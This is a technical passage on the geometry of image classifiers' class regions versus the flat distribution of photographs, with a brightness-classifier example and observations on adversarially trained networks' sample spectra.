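Photographs of a class can lie in a very flat cloud even when the region that a classifier assigns to the class is not flat. The flat Gaussian model describes only the photographs, but the classifier's regions together fill the whole input cube, because it has to label every possible input, including those that never occur.

This is true of the best classifiers as well as the fragile ones. For two flat Gaussians with the same covariance, the most accurate classifier has a linear boundary, and each class region extends without limit along every flat direction. In the two-coordinate example where B is uninformative, the robust weights (1, 0) and the fragile weights (1, 10) both give each class half of the plane.

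A classifier can have high-dimensional class regions and still be robust. Suppose a classifier separates nearly black pictures of CIFAR-10 size from nearly white ones by average brightness. Each class region is half of the cube, with a participation ratio close to 3,072. Yet an attacker who starts from a picture with every pixel at 0.1 needs an ℓ2 change of about 22 to reach the boundary at 0.5. A random noise image is next to the boundary because its average brightness is already close to 0.5. In this case, the distance from noise to the boundary is a poor measure of the classifier's robustness on the nearly black and nearly white pictures.

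Adversarial training makes the class regions of real networks somewhat more like the photographs. Samples from ordinary networks have equal power at all frequencies, like white noise. In samples from more robust networks, the power spectrum is closer to the 1/k² law of natural images, and the eigenvalues spread over a wider range. However, the widest directions of a robust network's region are only slightly better aligned with those of the photographs than random directions are, and none of the 18 networks reproduced the long tail of very small eigenvalues that makes the photographs flat.
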